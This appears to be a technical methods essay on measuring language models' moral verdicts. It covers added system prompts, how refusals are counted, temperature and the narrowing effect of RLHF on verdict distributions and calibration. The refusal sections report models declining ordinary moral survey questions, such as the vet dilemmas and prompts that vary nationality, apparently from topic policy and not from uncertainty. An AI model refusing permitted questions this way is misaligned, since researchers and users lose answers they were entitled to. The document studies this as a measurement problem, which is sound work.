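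- Anthropic's Claude client added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering, descriptions of 30 tools and about 5,500 characters about the working environment.
- OpenAI's Codex added a 21,335-character prompt, a further message of 6,718 characters and eight tools.
- Google's Gemini client added a "helpful assistant" instruction, 15 tools and a message about the session.

The dilemma that Huang sent through the Claude client was 1,295 characters long. That was only about 5% of the text the model received, even excluding the tool descriptions.

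Changing the clients' settings did not remove all the text they add to the prompt. The Claude client still added at minimum about 500 characters that identified the client and described its environment. Codex still added the instruction "Follow the user prompt." and descriptions of four tools, which used about 1,072 tokens. The clients also included the current date and their version number, so samples collected on different days have slightly different prompts even if the experimenter changes nothing.

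The stances Huang collected from Gemini 3 Flash through a client had a correlation of only 0.70 with those from direct requests. The average shift was 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to reverse many moderate stances. When Huang sent Flash-Lite exactly the same text by two routes, its stances shifted by only 0.055 on average. This suggests that the text added by the client matters more than the route, although the two comparisons used different models.

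The Gemini 3 Flash comparison does not isolate the effect of the client's text, because the client runs took place earlier and the direct runs included the one-line "helpful assistant" instruction. A check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why the timing matters. One measure of how strongly the order of the options affected its answers differed by −0.057 between the client and direct requests, but the same measure had changed by −0.091 over seven weeks within the client. The remaining difference of +0.034 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the apparent effect of the client was mostly a change over time. Huang had no such check for Gemini 3 Flash.

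The client and direct requests differed most clearly in the form of the answers. The share of answers that Huang's software could parse differed by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, but by 0.2 points or less for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning. A client can therefore make some models' answers hard to count while having little effect on others.

Text unrelated to morality can also affect moral judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added morally irrelevant text or images to moral questions, using a set of 60 examples. These additions could shift the models' judgements by more than 30%, though the typical effect may be smaller. Negative additions were particularly likely to lead to immoral choices.

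Huang recommends sending requests directly to the company's API and recording every parameter. An experimenter who has to use a client can use software to strip the added text from each request, then check what the client sends.

### No system prompt, or an average over many

One way to deal with these effects is to use no system prompt and treat the result as the model's default. This estimates the probability that the model gives a particular verdict when a developer sends only the question. The setup is easy to describe and repeat, which makes it useful for comparing models.

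A model can receive extra text even when a request has no system prompt. The template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for example, inserts a line describing the model as a helpful assistant. Companies' servers can also add text. Huang found that Claude models used exactly 29 more input tokens when an otherwise identical request set a fixed reasoning budget.

Researchers also have practical reasons to add text. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how much talking with a language model changes people's views on policy. The researchers wanted to test the models in their default configuration, but they told the models not to reveal their name or company because participants' opinions of a brand could have affected the results.

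Leaving out context can also reduce the number of usable answers. In the persona study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating for care with no persona was 2.00, while every other model scored at least 3.50. Its average for fairness was 3.00 with a standard error of 1.00, which is what two ratings, 2 and 4, would give. The model may have given usable ratings for only a few of the six questions on each topic. If so, these averages are weak evidence of its default views.

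Few ordinary users talk to a model with no system prompt, because apps usually add their own. Researchers can instead estimate what users typically see by averaging over the prompts that apps use:

P(verdict) = Σ w(s) × P(verdict given s)

Here s is a system prompt and w(s) is the share of conversations that use it. Suppose a general chat app has 60% of conversations, and the model answers "permissible" there 90% of the time. A legal assistant has 25%, and the model answers "permissible" there 50% of the time. A companion app has the other 15%, and the model answers "permissible" there 20% of the time. The weighted average is about 70%. If the chat app's share falls to 30% and the companion app's rises to 45%, the average falls to about 49%, and "wrong" becomes the more common verdict even though the model has not changed.

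Averaging also combines the variation within each app with the variation between apps. In the original example, the entropy of the pooled answers is 0.89 bits, while the average entropy within the three apps is 0.64 bits. The other 0.25 bits come from differences between the apps, which reflect their developers' choices as much as any doubt in the model.

The main difficulty in averaging over system prompts is finding how much weight to give each one. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, sorts the prompts' contents into seven topics and illustrates them with real examples from Anthropic and xAI. A researcher could test prompts like these but would also need to know how many conversations use each one, and companies rarely publish that. The weights also depend on whether the researcher wants to represent conversations, users or apps. A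 person who asks for moral advice every day would count many times in an average over conversations but only once in an average over users.

Researchers can avoid choosing weights for different system prompts by reporting how often the model gives each verdict under an empty system prompt and under each of several realistic ones. Readers can then see how much the verdict depends on the prompt and apply their own weights if they need an average.

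## How refusals are counted

A verdict's frequency is its share of the sampled answers, and that share depends on whether the total includes refusals. If the model refuses often, the same verdict can look like a clear favourite when refusals are left out and a minority answer when they are counted.

Refusals are missing data. Dropping them doesn't bias the result if they occur at random, but a model may refuse more often when it would otherwise have given one particular verdict. In a case about killing, it might answer "wrong" freely but refuse in most of the samples that would have ended in "permissible". Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". The samples alone cannot show whether this has happened, because they don't include the verdicts that the refusals replaced.

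### One tally, several frequencies

Suppose an experimenter asks a model the same moral question 100 times and gets 30 answers for verdict A, 10 for verdict B and 60 refusals.

| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Frequency of A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| Keep them as a third outcome | 30% | 1.30 bits |
| Split them evenly between A and B | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| Assume only that each replaced A or B | 30% to 90% | 0.47 to 1 bit |

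Dropping the refusals leaves 40 answers, of which 30 (75%) are for A. This percentage estimates how often the model gives A when it gives a verdict. It is based on fewer samples, so its 95% interval is wide, from 60% to 86%.

Keeping the refusals in the denominator gives 30%, which estimates the share of users who would receive A. This is the right number for measuring what advice people get. It does not mean that the model leans against A, since B appears only 10% of the time.

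The three-way entropy, the kind that *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used, is 1.30 bits here. Whether the model answers at all contributes 0.97 bits. Which verdict it gives contributes 0.32 bits, because the verdicts have an entropy of 0.81 bits but only 40% of samples contain one. Three quarters of the apparent moral uncertainty therefore comes from whether the model answers.

The range from 30% to 90% covers every way of assigning the 60 refusals to A or B. The frequency of A would be 30% if all of them replaced B answers and 90% if all of them replaced A answers. The range is as wide as the refusal rate, so collecting more samples does not narrow it.

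An experimenter who wants a narrower range has to assume something about how refusals depend on the verdict. Let g_A be the chance that the model answers when its verdict would be A, and g_B the same for B. Then

odds of A over B = (answers for A / answers for B) × (g_B / g_A)

The observed odds are 3 to 1 in favor of A. If the model is equally likely to answer whether it leans toward A or B, the odds stay at 3 to 1, which gives the same 75% as dropping the refusals. If it is twice as likely to answer when it leans toward A, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. In this tally, splitting the refusals evenly is equivalent to making this second assumption, so it is not neutral. B would be the more common verdict only if the model were more than three times as likely to answer when it leans toward A. Reporting that threshold lets readers judge how fragile A's lead is.

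Dropping refusals also gives more weight to the dilemmas that the model refuses less often when an experimenter pools answers from several dilemmas. Suppose a model answers two dilemmas 100 times each. On the first it never refuses, and it gives A 90 times and B 10 times. On the second it refuses 90 times, gives A once and gives B nine times. A makes up 83% of the pooled answers (91 of 110), but the average of its frequencies on the two dilemmas, 90% and 10%, is 50%.

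### Asking again, or forbidding refusals

Some experimenters repeat the question until the model answers. Getting 100 verdicts from the model above would take about 250 samples, and about 75 of those verdicts would be A. Repeating the question estimates the same quantity as dropping the refusals, with a narrower interval of 66% to 82%. It does not reduce the bias, and readers can't work out the 60% refusal rate unless the experimenter reports the number of attempts.

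Each attempt still needs a new conversation, because replying "please answer anyway" in the old one would let the refusal influence the next answer.

A forced-choice instruction, which forbids the model to decline, also changes the distribution, so it estimates the verdict probability under the new prompt. A model that refuses has not necessarily settled on a verdict and withheld it. The verdict it would have given is well defined only if we specify what change would make it answer, since different changes can produce different verdicts.

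The range of 30% to 90% provides a partial check on whether a forced-choice instruction only replaces refusals with verdicts. If the instruction raised the frequency of A to 97%, it must also have changed some B answers to A.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed in *My Answer is C* that the wording of an instruction can strongly affect how often models refuse. They gave six open chat models 414 survey questions about public issues. The loosest instruction asked the model to select one of the options, and stricter ones asked for a single letter or for an answer that began with one. Stricter instructions generally led to fewer refusals. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had the highest refusal rate, 51.4%, while the 70-billion version refused less than 10% of the time. These models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than how much they changed with the wording.

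The same study tested a shortcut that seems to avoid refusals. Instead of reading the model's reply, the experimenter takes the option letter with the highest probability of being the reply's first token. For the smallest Llama 2 model, this choice differed from the written reply on as many as 66.2% of the questions. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but not all. The shortcut works like a forced choice, since it measures which letter the model would write if its reply began with a letter. This model often began its replies in some other way.

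### How MoralChoice handled refusals

Scherrer and colleagues combined forced choice with dropping refusals in their 2023 survey. Some models had declined to take a side in early tests, so before every question the researchers told the model to give only the permitted answers and not to begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". All the survey's frequencies therefore come from models that had been told not to decline.

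The researchers excluded any remaining invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, they set its action likelihood for that form to 0.5. This treats total refusal as an even split between the two actions, which is the highest possible uncertainty. A model that always chose the same action on five forms and always refused on the sixth would get a marginal likelihood of 0.92 and an entropy of 0.41 bits, although it never chose the other action.

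Under these two rules, a single sample can also move the estimate from complete certainty to complete uncertainty. If a model refuses nine of ten times and gives action 1 once, its likelihood for that form is 1. If it refuses all ten times, the likelihood is 0.5.

Only Google's PaLM 2 refused in the clear-cut scenarios, returning an empty answer to about 1% of queries. PaLM 2, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and three small models refused relatively often in the ambiguous scenarios. Anthropic's claude-v1.3 sometimes objected that the question was prompting it to give an unethical answer.

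Small models may have copied some of their refusals from the answer rules. In the clear-cut scenarios, they often copied words such as "I cannot" from the rules and then added random text, and Scherrer and colleagues did not count these replies as refusals. In the ambiguous scenarios, small models commonly refused with only "I cannot", which could also be copied. If so, the rule against refusing caused some of the apparent refusals.

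PaLM 2 and gpt-3.5-turbo were also among the seven models that showed clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios. The 0.5 rule cannot have created those preferences, because it pulls a model's average towards an even split. Dropping refusals could have exaggerated them if the models refused mainly when they would otherwise have chosen the less common action.

### Refusals on the trolley and footbridge cases

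In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. They used a lever version of the trolley case and the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. The lever prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths.

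Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four OpenAI models and then tried other wordings, with 100 requests for each. One wording put "No" before "Yes", another described the scenario in full, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, often refused to answer the footbridge case. The table shows how often they approved of pushing.

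| Model and wording | Yes | Refused | Yes, refusals dropped | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, original | 2% | 86% | 14% | 2% to 88% |
| o3-mini, "No" first | 2% | 52% | 4% | 2% to 54% |
| o3-mini, described | 71% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| o3, original | 5% | 55% | 11% | 5% to 60% |
| o3, "No" first | 6% | 28% | 8% | 6% to 34% |
| o3, described | 43% | 30% | 61% | 43% to 73% |

The refusals did not hide a single verdict that a better prompt could uncover. The "No"-first wording reduced o3-mini's refusals by 34 points, all of which went to "No", which suggests that the refusals were hiding disapproval. The full description of the case suggests the opposite, because it ended o3-mini's refusals and 71% of the answers approved of pushing. That is well above the range of 2% to 54% for the "No"-first wording, so the description must have changed verdicts as well as replaced refusals.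 When Himmelreich asked what was permissible, refusals were again uncommon, and 53% of o3-mini's answers approved, compared with 9% of o3's.

GPT-4o's answers on the ordinary trolley case raise the same problem. With the original wording, 14% were "Yes", 17% were "No", 21% were refusals, and 48% discussed the dilemma without giving a clear answer. Among the clear answers alone, 45% were "Yes". That share was 100% when the prompt described the scenario and 99% when it asked about permissibility.

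Himmelreich concludes that refusal and indecision had masked a utilitarian disposition, and blames the advisory phrase "Should I". The numbers support only part of this. Even if every refusal and unclear reply to the original wording had been a "Yes", only 83% of the answers would have been "Yes". The other 17% were clear "No" answers. The new wordings removed those too, so they changed clear verdicts and did not just reveal hidden ones. By Himmelreich's account, the described version replaced only the opening sentence and kept "Should I pull the lever?", yet the refusals disappeared there too, so the advisory phrase cannot be enough to cause them. The third wording also asks a different moral question, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

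The refusal rate also changed over time. With the same version of GPT-4o and the same prompt, Pfeffer and colleagues recorded refusals in 1.7% of samples, and Himmelreich later recorded them in 13.7% on 5 March 2026. Nine days after that, the refusal rate in the smaller test was 21%, and the share of "Yes" answers had fallen from 30% to 14%. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed safety filters outside the model, though other changes to the service could explain the shift.

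### Recognising a refusal

These tallies depend on what the experimenter counts as a refusal. Himmelreich, following the original study, separated flat refusals from replies that apologised for having no straightforward answer and then discussed the dilemma at length. Counting both kinds as refusals would have reclassified many of GPT-4o's unclear replies.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers remove refusals before checking models for bias. Its prompts varied a person's nationality and mental health. One set asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room, and the other asked what should be done in situations such as allocating housing assistance. Three small open models produced 360 responses to each set at temperature 1. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about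 North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

After the usual filtering, the second set contains two of Llama's responses about North Koreans and 27 about Americans. If both responses about North Koreans gave the same verdict, the 95% interval for that verdict's probability would still run from 34% to 100%. A table of verdict frequencies that left out the refusals could show the two groups side by side without indicating that one column was based on only two responses.

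Kashif and colleagues tested seven automatic bias-scoring tools and found that keeping the refusals did not help. The tools that could distinguish biased from unbiased text mostly rated polite refusals as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the scores and using a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer.

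Small software details can change the count. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", but their original search missed 20 Llama refusals written with a curved apostrophe. Without those 20, the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. Their filter also removed any explanation shorter than 50 characters, which makes sense for explanations but would remove every one-word verdict in a moral survey.

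A second model can sort replies more flexibly. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) used GPT-5-nano to label every output as a valid response or a refusal, and compared refusal rates across cultural settings. But the sorting model may also refuse. When Huang used two models to sort decisions written in free text, Claude Opus declined to sort 294 of them, all about the same two dilemmas involving a vet. The other sorter, a GPT model, assigned 291 of the 294 to the same verdict. This doesn't prove that the verdict caused the refusals, because nearly every answer on those dilemmas may have favoured it. But an experimenter who used only Claude Opus and dropped the decisions it declined to sort would have lost answers almost entirely from one verdict.

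### What a refusal might express

If refusals express moral uncertainty, they should be most common on dilemmas where the model's verdicts are most evenly split. The MoralChoice results loosely fit this prediction, since models refused more often in ambiguous scenarios than in clear ones. But the ambiguous scenarios also involve more sensitive subjects, such as assisted suicide, and both actions in each one are potentially objectionable. Claude-v1.3's response that a question was unethical sounds more like a rejection of both actions than uncertainty about which to choose.

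In Huang's study, refusals match moral uncertainty poorly. Huang's software flagged 4.30% of the 1.35 million trials, about 58,000, as refusals, and the great majority concerned the two vet dilemmas. If the trials were divided equally among the 20 dilemmas, models refused roughly four in ten questions about those two. They rarely refused on the other 18, although some models were close to a tie on nearly all of them.

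The pattern of refusals suggests a policy on the topic that comes from training or the provider. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the vet dilemmas every time in a check that asked the question in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 471 to 479 of 480 rating questions about them when it ran without reasoning or at low effort. It refused none in the same period with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. It barely reasoned at that setting, so careful thought about the dilemmas is unlikely to explain the difference. Changing the budget may instead have changed how the service handled the request.

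Wang and colleagues found an even clearer case of refusals that don't seem to reflect moral uncertainty. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which each question has an accepted right answer. A model with doubts about hard dilemmas should still answer some easy questions. Llama 3.1's refusals about North Koreans also suggest a cause other than uncertainty, because changing a person's nationality does not make it harder to decide whether they should get housing assistance.

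A model may also engage with a moral question but decline to put its judgement on a numerical scale. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of Huang's 121 flagged replies did this, and 81 of these concerned assisted suicide. It is accurate to record such replies as missing ratings but not to read them as doubt about the right course, since a model can favour one course and still decline to rate it.

An experimenter can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the model refuses because of the answer format, it should give a verdict when it can answer in its own words. If it refuses because of a policy about the topic, it should refuse clear and balanced cases on that topic at similar rates. If it refuses because it is uncertain, it should refuse less often as the case becomes clearer, and the dilemmas it refuses most should also be the ones where its answers are most divided under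 a wording that produces no refusals.

A model may refuse more often on balanced cases without being uncertain about them, because its developer might have trained it to decline questions on which people disagree. The refusals would then reflect the developer's view of which questions are contested. Comparing refusals with the spread of the model's own verdicts helps detect such a policy, because the model would refuse contested questions even where its verdicts were nearly unanimous.

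### How temperature changes the refusal rate

When the first token decides between a verdict and a refusal, the one-token formula treats refusal as another option. Lowering the temperature makes refusals more common if refusal is the model's most likely response. For example, a model that gives 30% A, 10% B and 60% refusals at T = 1 would give about 20% A, 2% B and 78% refusals at T = 0.5.

| Temperature | A | B | Refusal | A, refusals dropped |
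|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 47% | 63% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | practically 0% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

Among the answers, the frequency of A changes with temperature exactly as it would if the model never refused. But answers become rare as the temperature falls, and at T = 0.1 an experimenter would need about 1,000 samples to get one. If refusal instead had a probability of only 20% at T = 1, with 60% for A and 20% for B, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce that probability to 9%.

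In free-text answers, a low temperature can favour refusals, as it favoured "Yes" in the example with four openings. This is because refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, while real answers can open in many ways. Suppose a refusal always begins with the same token, which has a probability of 0.3, and answers begin with any of seven other tokens, each with a probability of 0.1. The model refuses 30% of the time at T = 1, 56% at T = 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding. A study at temperature zero could then report that a model refuses a question that it answers for most users.

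Sampling cut-offs such as top-p can hide refusals. If a model choosing a single token gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.32 and refusal 0.08, a top-p of 0.9 removes the refusal option, so the model appears always to answer.

A filter that blocks a question before the model sees it produces the same refusal rate at every temperature. A flat rate across a temperature sweep is therefore some evidence of a filter, but only if the rate is well below 100%. A model that refuses almost every time at T = 1 will also have a nearly flat rate at lower temperatures, so an experimenter would have to sample above T = 1 to distinguish it from a filter.

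## What chat tuning does to the distribution at temperature one

Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities without rescaling them. Training a base model fits these probabilities to its training text, so its samples at T = 1 should resemble that text. Chat tuning changes the probabilities, and some tuning methods can turn a modest majority among human raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Experiments on factual, survey and random-choice questions mostly find more lopsided answers after tuning.

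### Why temperature 1 is special for a base model

Developers train a base model to predict each next token in a passage. The loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

Suppose one kind of passage continues with "permissible" 70% of the time and "wrong" 30% of the time, and the model gives "permissible" a probability of q. The average loss is

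−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The expected log loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.07 at q = 0.97, with its minimum at exactly q = 0.7. A model that is nearly certain of the majority answer does worse than one that splits evenly, because its loss is large in the 30% of cases where the other word follows.

The same holds for any number of tokens. The average loss equals the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the *KL divergence* Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the distribution of the text and Q is the model's distribution. The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

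The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a base model that matched its training text at every token would also match it on whole answers, and therefore on verdicts. This holds only at T = 1. At T = 0.5, a 70/30 split between two verdicts would become 84/16 and no longer match the text.

Real base models only approximate this. Most passages occur once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and the wording of a prompt affects which ones it treats as similar. A question about Abe's trolley may get a different split of answers when written as an exam question than when written as a forum post. A base model may also continue a question with more questions instead of an answer, so experimenters usually put a few worked examples before the question.

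### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, often the first stage of chat tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining, but on example answers written by people or other models. Sampling at temperature 1 still draws from the model's learned distribution, but the samples now resemble the example answers instead of the pretraining text. If the examples treat a kind of act as wrong 95% of the time, a well-fitted model will do so too, even if writers in the pretraining text were evenly divided.

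Example answers can easily be less varied than ordinary text. A developer may give all the writers the same guidelines, or keep only the answer that a reviewer liked best for each question. Answers from another model may already lack variety. This would fit a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that the analysis identified instruction tuning and the use of model-generated data as the main causes of poor calibration in tuned models.

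### What reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at

Reinforcement learning makes answers more probable when they get a high score, called a reward. The reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers human raters would prefer. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to keep the model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

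Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the starting one. The developer sets the constant β, which determines how much the KL penalty counts.

We can find the best possible π by defining a new distribution,

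π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that for r(y) in the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*. Training therefore pushes the model toward the starting distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β).

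This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. For two answers A and B, taking the logarithm of the ratio gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (r_A − r_B)/β

Suppose A and B are one-word verdicts, and 60% of raters prefer A. Reward models often use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the odds that a rater prefers A to B are exp(r_A − r_B). Odds of 60 to 40 mean a reward difference of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the starting model is evenly split, training with β = 1 gives odds of 1.5, or 60% for A. Training with β = 0.1 gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is 98% for A. Setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as a Bayesian counting the raters' opinion as ten independent pieces of evidence.

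| β | A after training, starting from 50% | A after training, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% |

Raters who split 60/40 can thus produce a model that gives one verdict 98% of the time. The raters are equally unsure at β = 0.1 and β = 1, so the spread of the model's verdicts depends on a technical constant as well as on moral views. As β approaches zero, the aim of training becomes to give the highest-scoring verdict every time, even if the raters preferred it by only 51 to 49.

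If the starting model gives A a probability of 30%, the leading verdict changes from B to A when β falls below about 0.48, because the raters' preference for A then outweighs the starting model's preference for B.

Rewards for style can also shift verdicts in longer answers. Suppose raters have no moral preference, but answers that end in "permissible" receive 0.2 more reward because they are better written. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of "permissible" by e², or about 7.4, and turns an even split into 88/12.

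The formula describes the aim of training, but training usually stops before reaching it. A learned reward can also differ from what raters think. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise two 2025 papers that apply these ideas to calibration. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which trains models to be overconfident. Xiao and colleagues attribute poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which optimising for human preferences makes the model neglect other answers that may be correct. The table shows the simplest form of this narrowing.

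### Why no temperature recovers the earlier split in general

An experimenter might hope to undo this by raising the temperature. If L is the log-odds of A over B in the starting model, and D is the raters' reward difference r_A − r_B, the tuned model's log-odds are L + D/β. Temperature divides them by T, so the starting value returns only if

T = 1 + D/(βL)

A single temperature works perfectly in the special case where the raters' odds match the starting model's odds on every question. Then D = L, and training has multiplied all the log-odds by 1 + 1/β, so sampling at temperature 1 + 1/β restores their starting values.

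In other cases, the temperature needed to recover the starting model's split varies from question to question. Suppose the starting model splits 80/20 on two dilemmas, and training moves the first to 90/10 and the second to 98/2. Recovering the 80/20 split takes a temperature of about 1.6 for the first and 2.8 for the second. Without the starting model to compare against, the experimenter can't know which temperature a dilemma needs.

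When training reverses which verdict is more likely, no temperature recovers the starting model's probabilities. In the table, a model that starts at 30% for A ends at 96% when β = 0.1. Temperature cannot change which of two answer tokens is more likely, so A stays above 50% however high the temperature goes. If the starting model was exactly tied, a tuned model that favors either answer would need an infinite temperature to return to the tie.

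### Calibration before and after tuning

On factual questions, researchers can check a model's probabilities against the right answers. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are correct.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because even the largest model rarely chose it. Models could also underuse an option such as "neither act is clearly right" in a moral survey, so a model's rarely choosing it would be weak evidence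 that the model is confident about which act is right.

The same paper includes a short experiment on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These models looked very badly calibrated at T = 1, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three separate evaluations. With two options, that change would turn a probability of 92% into about 73%. A single temperature would work if training had multiplied the log-odds by roughly the same factor on all these questions, which is plausible for factual questions, where raters and the pretraining text usually favour the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues warned, though, that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature could not fix.

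More recent models show larger distortions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, the multiple-choice test with accepted right answers. They measured expected calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by the model's confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They tested the tuned models with and without the chat template.

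The average error was 6.2 percentage points for the base models, 19.3 for the tuned models without the template and 22.0 with it. Tuning accounts for 13.1 points of the increase and the template for 2.7, although accuracy rose slightly at each step. The template made calibration worse in all six models, but by only 0.2 points in the smaller Qwen3 model. The effect of tuning varied much more. With tuning and the template, the error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

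Leaving out the chat template does not restore a base model's distribution, because it removes only about a sixth of the extra error. It also tests the model in a format that its users never see.

Asking a model how sure it is introduces another distortion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a factual question and a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models gave higher confidence when the answer appeared in their own earlier turn than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. The average gap was 16 points when the researchers read the probability of the token for "true", 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Asking "How sure are you?" after a moral verdict could inflate the reported confidence for the same reason. Moving the verdict into the user's message should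 reduce the inflation. This change improved calibration on the factual questions, but the tuned models were still worse calibrated than their base versions when asked directly.

### Models that describe a split but cannot produce it

Calibration tests compare a model's probabilities with the truth. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a test that is closer to measuring a verdict frequency. They gave models an explicit set of probabilities, asked for one random draw, and repeated the request 200 times at T = 1 with top-p switched off.

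When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. A sampler that followed those percentages would do this with a probability of about 10⁻³¹. When the percentages were swapped, GPT-4o answered B in all 200 calls, so the instruction did affect the answer. When told to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5 and never choose 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the excluded options but did not split its answers evenly. When the prompt gave no percentages, it answered A every time.

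Asking for a 70/30 split made the model less random, strengthening its already extreme preference for A. Without the instruction, A's score was 6.5 above B's, which gives B a chance of about 1 in 670. With the instruction, the gap grew to 14.75, and B's chance fell to about 1 in 2.5 million.

The researchers measured errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With two options, this is the absolute difference in either option's frequency, so 100/0 instead of 70/30 is an error of 0.30.

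Eight ways of asking the model for a single draw all gave an average error between 0.43 and 0.52 over five target distributions. They included showing the model 20 example draws, telling it about its bias, and asking it to reason step by step. On the 70/30 task, seven of the eight still produced A every time. The eighth, an explicit warning about the bias, reduced the error on that task to 0.125 but increased it on three of the other four.

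In one test, GPT-4o had to choose a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. A uniformly random number would give A 70% of the time, but GPT-4o's numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. It chose 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to choose 42, it chose 37 about half the time.

GPT-4o was much more accurate when it described the distribution than when it drew from it. In one call it returned the probabilities 0.70 and 0.30. Across the five tasks, the average error was 0.03, whether the model wrote out the probabilities or listed 20 example draws. The listed items came in nearly the same order in every call, so they were not independent draws. The model seems to have composed a list with the right proportions.

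The model's success at describing the distribution in the 70/30 task means little, because the prompt contained the numbers. The researchers' test on 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys is better evidence because the model had to supply the proportions itself. GPT-4o first answered each question once as each of 100 invented people, who differed in race, sex, age, education, income and political party. Its average error against the real survey results was 0.46. When asked for the distribution of answers in a single call, with no invented people, its average error was 0.22.

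The invented people also answered very consistently. In a smaller test, the researchers ran 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and 57 produced the same answer every time. Each description fits many thousands of people with different opinions, so a method meant to reproduce the survey should show more variation, even though a single real person would presumably give the same answer on most days.

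Five other tuned models had similar problems, with some exceptions. On the 70/30 task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the more likely answer in 100% of calls, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 gave it in 99%. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to 70%, at 83%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came closest, at 77%. GPT-5.4's answers also varied far more when it picked a number between 1 and 100, with its most common number appearing in only 11% of calls. It still missed several of the more complicated targets by a wide margin, but tuning does not always collapse a model's answers to one. All five models described the distributions almost perfectly.

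### Where in training the spread narrows

Jang and colleagues also compared base and chat-tuned versions of three open models, using five target distributions and 200 draws for each.

| Model | Average error, base | Average error, chat | 70/30 error, base | 70/30 error, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

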